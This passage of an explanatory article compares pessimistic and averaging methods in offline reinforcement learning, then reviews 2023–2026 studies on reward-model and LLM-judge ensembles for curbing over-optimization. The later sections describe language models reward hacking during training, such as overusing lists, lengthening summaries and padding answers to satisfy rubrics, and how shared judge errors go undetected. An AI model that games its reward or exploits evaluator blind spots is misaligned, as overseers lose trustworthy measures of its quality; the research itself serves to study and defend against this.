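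Ghosh and others proposed this Bayesian formulation of offline learning in 2022. But their algorithm, APE-V, was still pessimistic, according to Ni and colleagues, because it took the minimum over several value estimates. Its results therefore provide little evidence about averaging alone.

### Thirty-three datasets

Ni and colleagues then built NEUBAY, a system that averages on realistic problems without a penalty. It trains 100 networks to predict the result of each action. For each imagined run, it picks one network at random and uses it throughout, so the agent practises in many possible worlds. The agent has a memory and can work out during a run which kind of world it is in.

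They tested it on 33 datasets. Besides the 12 D4RL walking and running tasks, these include nine similar ones from the NeoRL benchmark, where the recorded behaviour is less varied. In the Adroit tasks, a robotic arm has to handle a pen, a door or a hammer, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The last column gives the best result among conservative methods that also use a world model:

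| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The best conservative method had the higher average every time, though a different method led on Adroit and on AntMaze. Most of the other methods' scores come from earlier papers, where training lasted one to three million steps, while NEUBAY trained for two million on the D4RL walking and running tasks. Given these differences, the 3.5-point gap on the walking and running tasks is too small to mean much, but the gap on AntMaze is large enough to matter.

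The averages hide a clearer pattern. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and the range of situations it covered, and counted how often NEUBAY was among the best methods, allowing for chance:

- low-quality behaviour: 5 of 11 datasets
- medium quality, moderate coverage: 5 of 7
- medium quality, narrow coverage: 3 of 15

As the bandit experiment suggested, averaging did best when the recorded behaviour was poor or varied enough to leave room for improvement. When the record showed fairly good behaviour in a narrow range of situations, staying close to it was usually better. NEUBAY achieved the highest average score so far on seven datasets, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. Its results varied widely between runs on some tasks, including one where the average was 24.5 and the standard deviation was 28.5.

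AntMaze is a poor test of pessimism itself. The robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and its collisions with walls are hard to model. In the larger mazes, the robot often stayed near the start. Adding a penalty made it do even worse, so something other than pessimism must explain why the best conservative method leads on AntMaze.

### What happens when a penalty is added

The fairest comparison keeps everything else the same. Ni and colleagues added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY, dividing the disagreement by its average over the dataset so that λ would mean roughly the same thing everywhere. For Adroit and AntMaze, the table leaves out the datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero:

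| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL tasks, a mild penalty of 0.2 made almost no difference to the average score, and a strong one lowered it. But the average under the mild penalty depends heavily on one dataset, hopper-medium, which records a one-legged robot controlled by a partly trained policy. The mild penalty raised the score on that dataset from 54.2 to 105.8 and lowered the average across the others from 82.5 to 78.1.

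Other datasets also benefited from the penalty, but at different strengths. The score rose from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random with a λ of 0.04, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on pen-human with a λ of 1. Choosing the best of the five λ values separately for each D4RL walking and running task would give an average score of 86.8, higher than that of any method in the comparison. Using one strength for all tasks therefore loses much of the penalty's potential benefit.

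The comparison also favours averaging somewhat, because Ni and colleagues chose the system's other settings to work well without a penalty and kept them when they added one. A version designed around the penalty might have done better.

### Why the length of imagined runs matters

Without a penalty, the system needs another way to control inflated values. Its main protection is to let the agent practise in long imagined runs. If a run lasts H steps, the estimate of an action's value is

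sum of the discounted rewards in the run + γ^H × estimated value of the final situation

The inflation comes mostly from the last term. With a discount factor of 0.99, the overestimate of 50 in the earlier example shrinks to about 45 after 10 steps and about 4 after 256 steps.

The model's errors build up over long runs, so NEUBAY ends a run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalizes the signals inside each network, which limits how far one predicted step can move the robot. On most tasks, the longer runs lasted between 64 and 512 steps.

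The length of the runs mattered more than the penalty. When Ni and colleagues ended imagined runs as soon as disagreement exceeded its 99.9th percentile in the data, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 69.6. It fell to 45.1 at the 99th percentile and 22.5 at the 90th. The agent's value estimates had become far too high. Averaging therefore still depends on using uncertainty carefully here, but the agent uses it to decide when to end an imagined run rather than to lower its estimates.

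The number of networks also mattered. With 20 networks instead of 100, the average score was 71.6, and with 5 it was 65.9. A small ensemble leaves out many of the models that fit the data, and averaging over the rest gives no protection against the missing ones.

Memory made less difference to walking and running than the bandit experiment would suggest. An agent that saw only its present situation averaged 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, and on the NeoRL tasks it scored slightly higher than the agent with memory (66.8 against 64.7). Ni and colleagues suggest that a single observation in these tasks is often enough to identify which model applies. In AntMaze, where the robot has to learn the layout as it goes, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. So the ability to adapt over time, the strongest argument for averaging in the bandit and the fishery, explains only a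 small part of averaging's success at walking and running.

### Other designs from 2026

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also average over an ensemble of networks without penalizing uncertainty. Their method, PSPO, changes each network's weight in the average during training. This weight is proportional to exp(−β × D), where D is the average squared difference between the agent's current value estimates and those that the network's predictions imply. If β is 1 and D is 0, 1 and 4 for three networks, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

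The weights here depend on how closely each network matches the agent's own estimates, whereas an ordinary posterior would depend on how well each network predicted the recorded data. If the agent's estimates were too high, a network that shared the error could therefore gain weight.

Lin and colleagues describe the method as free of pessimism and report better results than leading methods on standard benchmarks, but the method penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. The probability of each action is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(value/α), where α is the strength of this penalty. If α is 1 and the reference policy takes an action 1 per cent of the time, the agent takes it only about 7 per cent of the time, even if it is worth 2 more than the alternatives. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of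 zero, so in the two-armed bandit, an agent whose reference policy copied the record would never try the second arm. The results therefore support combining averaging with another kind of caution, rather than averaging alone.

Pessimistic methods can also use long simulated runs. ADM-v2, another method from 2026, simulates complete episodes of up to 1,000 steps and keeps a penalty for uncertainty. Ni and colleagues report that it performs strongly and that long runs helped most when the penalty was strong. With a light penalty, very long runs could lower its scores. Long runs and penalties may therefore work better together than either side's earlier experiments suggested.

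### Choosing the settings without trials

Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by running the trained agent in the true environment and keeping the values that scored best. Most of the methods they compare it with were tuned in much the same way. Nobody could do this in a real application of offline learning, because the purpose is to avoid such trials. The published scores of both pessimistic and averaging methods are therefore closer to what a user who already knew good settings could achieve than to what someone with only recorded data should expect.

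Choosing settings from recorded data alone is hard. Jiang and Xie consider a choice between two candidate value functions, one of which is known to be exactly right. Standard methods can't identify the right one without further assumptions, even when the data have good coverage. Other methods can, but they need more complicated conditions on the data.

Ni and colleagues suggest testing settings in the learned models instead. This would require no real-world trials, but a test inside the ensemble can't detect an error that all its networks share. They also advise using a penalty again where safety is critical. The user would still have to choose its strength, and on hopper-medium the wrong choice between 0 and 0.2 halved the score.

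## Does taking the lowest score among several reward models work?

Developers of language models can be as unsure of what people want as of how the world works. They usually train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers in place of a human reader. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developers fit the reward model so that

Probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

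If A scores 1 point more than B, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent.

The developers then look for answers with high scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model so that its answers score higher. Either way, the search tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, much as picking the best of 100 treatments on little data tends to find one whose results were lucky. As the search goes on, the score keeps rising, but the true quality rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

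Each reward model is in effect a hypothesis about what people want, and many reward models can fit the same comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretraining runs (the initial training on general text) usually disagreed about which of 16 answers was best.

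### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R1(a) to Rk(a) that k reward models give to an answer a:

- Mean(a) = (R1(a) + … + Rk(a)) / k
- Lowest(a) = minimum of R1(a), …, Rk(a)
- Penalized(a) = Mean(a) − λ × variance of R1(a), …, Rk(a)

The lowest score is never too high as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer. That model can be a different one for each answer, so no single model has to be accurate on all of them.

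Suppose three reward models score four answers to a question, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent but unusual | 3 | 3, 3, −2 | 1.3 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Nonsense | −3 | 7, −1, −1 | 1.7 | −1 | −5.4 |
| Long and wrong | −2 | 5, 4, 4 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

Among the first three answers, the mean selects the nonsense because one model scores it far too high. The other two rules select the ordinary answer. They reject the excellent one because the third model is broken and gives low scores to anything unusual. One bad hypothesis can rule out an answer, just as M3 ruled out Bold. If the long answer is available, all three rules select it because all three models give higher scores to longer answers.

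*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three rules are related through Hansen and Sargent's exponential penalty. A very large θ gives the mean, and a θ close to zero gives the minimum. The variance penalty, with λ equal to 1/(2θ), is the same approximation that offline learning uses, and it is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. For other distributions it can be too lenient, as it was for Bold, or too harsh, as it is for the nonsense, which gets a penalized score of −5.4 although no model scored it below −1. The exact formula with the matching θ of 1 gives −0.6. The variance estimated from an ensemble of five also has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

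### Five reward models and a gold standard

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, so Coste and colleagues followed an earlier design by Leo Gao and others, in which a much larger "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, while the small reward models in most of their experiments had 44 million. They trained five small models on the gold model's preferences between answers to 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed. In one version they flipped 25 per cent of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

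In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat the average single reward model. The gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher without label noise and up to about 75 per cent higher with it. Of the three rules, only the mean eventually over-optimized when there was noise. The mean also achieved large gains, so much of the benefit came from using five models instead of one.

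Taking the minimum score or applying the variance penalty reduced over-optimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a penalty for moving away from the original language model, measured by relative entropy. With either rule, a weight of 0.01 on this penalty was enough and did not noticeably lower performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

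Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed. With clean labels, the variance of their scores almost tripled during training on the mean but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean produced answers that only some of the models overrated.

The design favoured ensembles in one respect, because the flipped labels were random and so did not train the models to prefer any particular kind of bad answer. But human annotators can have consistent biases, which every reward model trained on their choices may learn.

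### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of a gold model's. They compared ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model and a separate language model to evaluate the results. The table shows how often the larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original language model, in per cent. The selection was from 64 summaries or 32 replies in a dialogue, and the five models came from separate pretraining runs:

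| Rule | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Median | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Lowest score | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Taking the lowest score worked better than using a single model but worse than taking the mean. The cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries, and only with the smallest reward models. Variety among the models also helped, as the mean's results fell to 87.3 and 80.5 per cent when all five shared a pretraining run.

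Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable, as the missing cost under M1 showed. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a question without changing its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

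Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent in reinforcement learning. About 8 per cent of the answers in the dialogue data were formatted as lists, compared with about 50 per cent of the model's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the reward models' training data, into a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

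These results are for ensembles that used the mean. Using the minimum can't correct an error that all five models share, but it might have limited the use of lists. When the researchers trained against each reward model separately, the share of answers that used lists rose to about half for only three of the five.

### Blending one model with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, thought the pure worst case too conservative and too dependent on which reward models are in the set. They choose one "nominal" model as the best guess and maximize

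s × (expected score under the nominal model) + (1 − s) × (lowest expected score under any model)

This has the same form as epsilon-contamination, with ε equal to 1 − s. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, training with s at 0.4 found the best response to every prompt, while training on one reward model did not. The method also did better than standard training on several benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and was more stable in long runs.

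The blend protects against overrated answers only if the nominal model is a good choice. Among the first three answers in the table, with s at 0.4, the nonsense scores 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × (−1) = 2.2 and beats the ordinary answer if the nominal model is the one that overrates the nonsense. If the second model is the nominal one, the nonsense scores −1 and the ordinary answer wins. Yan and colleagues used a network with five outputs, each giving a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. For each answer, they took the least uncertain output as the nominal model. All five outputs share the rest of the network, so they may well share errors.

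### How independent are panels of judges?

Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as a judge instead of training a reward model. The judge often grades answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Recent measurements suggest that combining judges from several companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the panel is worth about

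k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

These shared errors matter most when we take the lowest score. With yes-or-no verdicts, that means accepting an answer only if every judge accepts it. In Kohli's test, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time if the judges had been independent.

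*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out how shared errors limit best-of-n sampling when the judges' scores are averaged. Suppose each judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average amount by which the mean score overrates the highest-scoring of 32 answers is then at most 2.6 with one judge, 2.1 with four, and 1.9 even with an unlimited number.

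They also compared the rules directly, using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. The differences between the three ensemble rules are far too small to show which is better. The language model that wrote the answers was also weak, solving only about 3 per cent of problems per attempt. However, the minimum overstated the quality of its selected answers more than the mean did.

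### Using disagreement in training

Averaging several judges does not reliably prevent over-optimization in training either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that used the average of four language models' judgements as the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first and then fell.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had more success by discarding answers on which two judges disagreed. They trained a small Qwen3 model on medical questions, using judges that rated each answer from 1 to 5. Training on the plain average of ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307 on the HealthBench test, below the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone. They also paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the rating given with more certainty, and ignored any answer on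 which the ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. This gave a score of 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the better of the two judges alone. In science, the gain was not statistically significant.

The method is sensitive to the cut-off. On the data used for tuning, lowering it from 1.2 points to 1 reduced the score from 0.365 to 0.235, which is worse than ignoring nothing.

Liu and colleagues did not test the minimum, but their examples show where it could do better than their method, which discards cases where the two judges disagree. One rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The language model argued the opposite, and GPT-4o-mini rated its answer 4.99 while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Taking the minimum would have penalized this answer, but their method discarded it, so the language model learned nothing from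 it. They acknowledge that discarding disagreements can remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem. In runs with this pair of judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of the discarded cases, so taking the minimum would have meant using DeepSeek's rating in almost all of them.

### Finding a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. The long, wrong answer in the table scored 5, 4 and 4, and an excellent answer could have received the same scores. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a human expert's opinion or a mathematical answer that a program can check.

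The error can also be in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with one judge and checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the training judge that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share on medical questions rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

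Even with the stronger judge, frontier models that graded with the rubric rated the trained model's answers above the original model's, while those that graded without it did the reverse. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Taking the lowest score among judges that all use the same rubric would not have corrected this.
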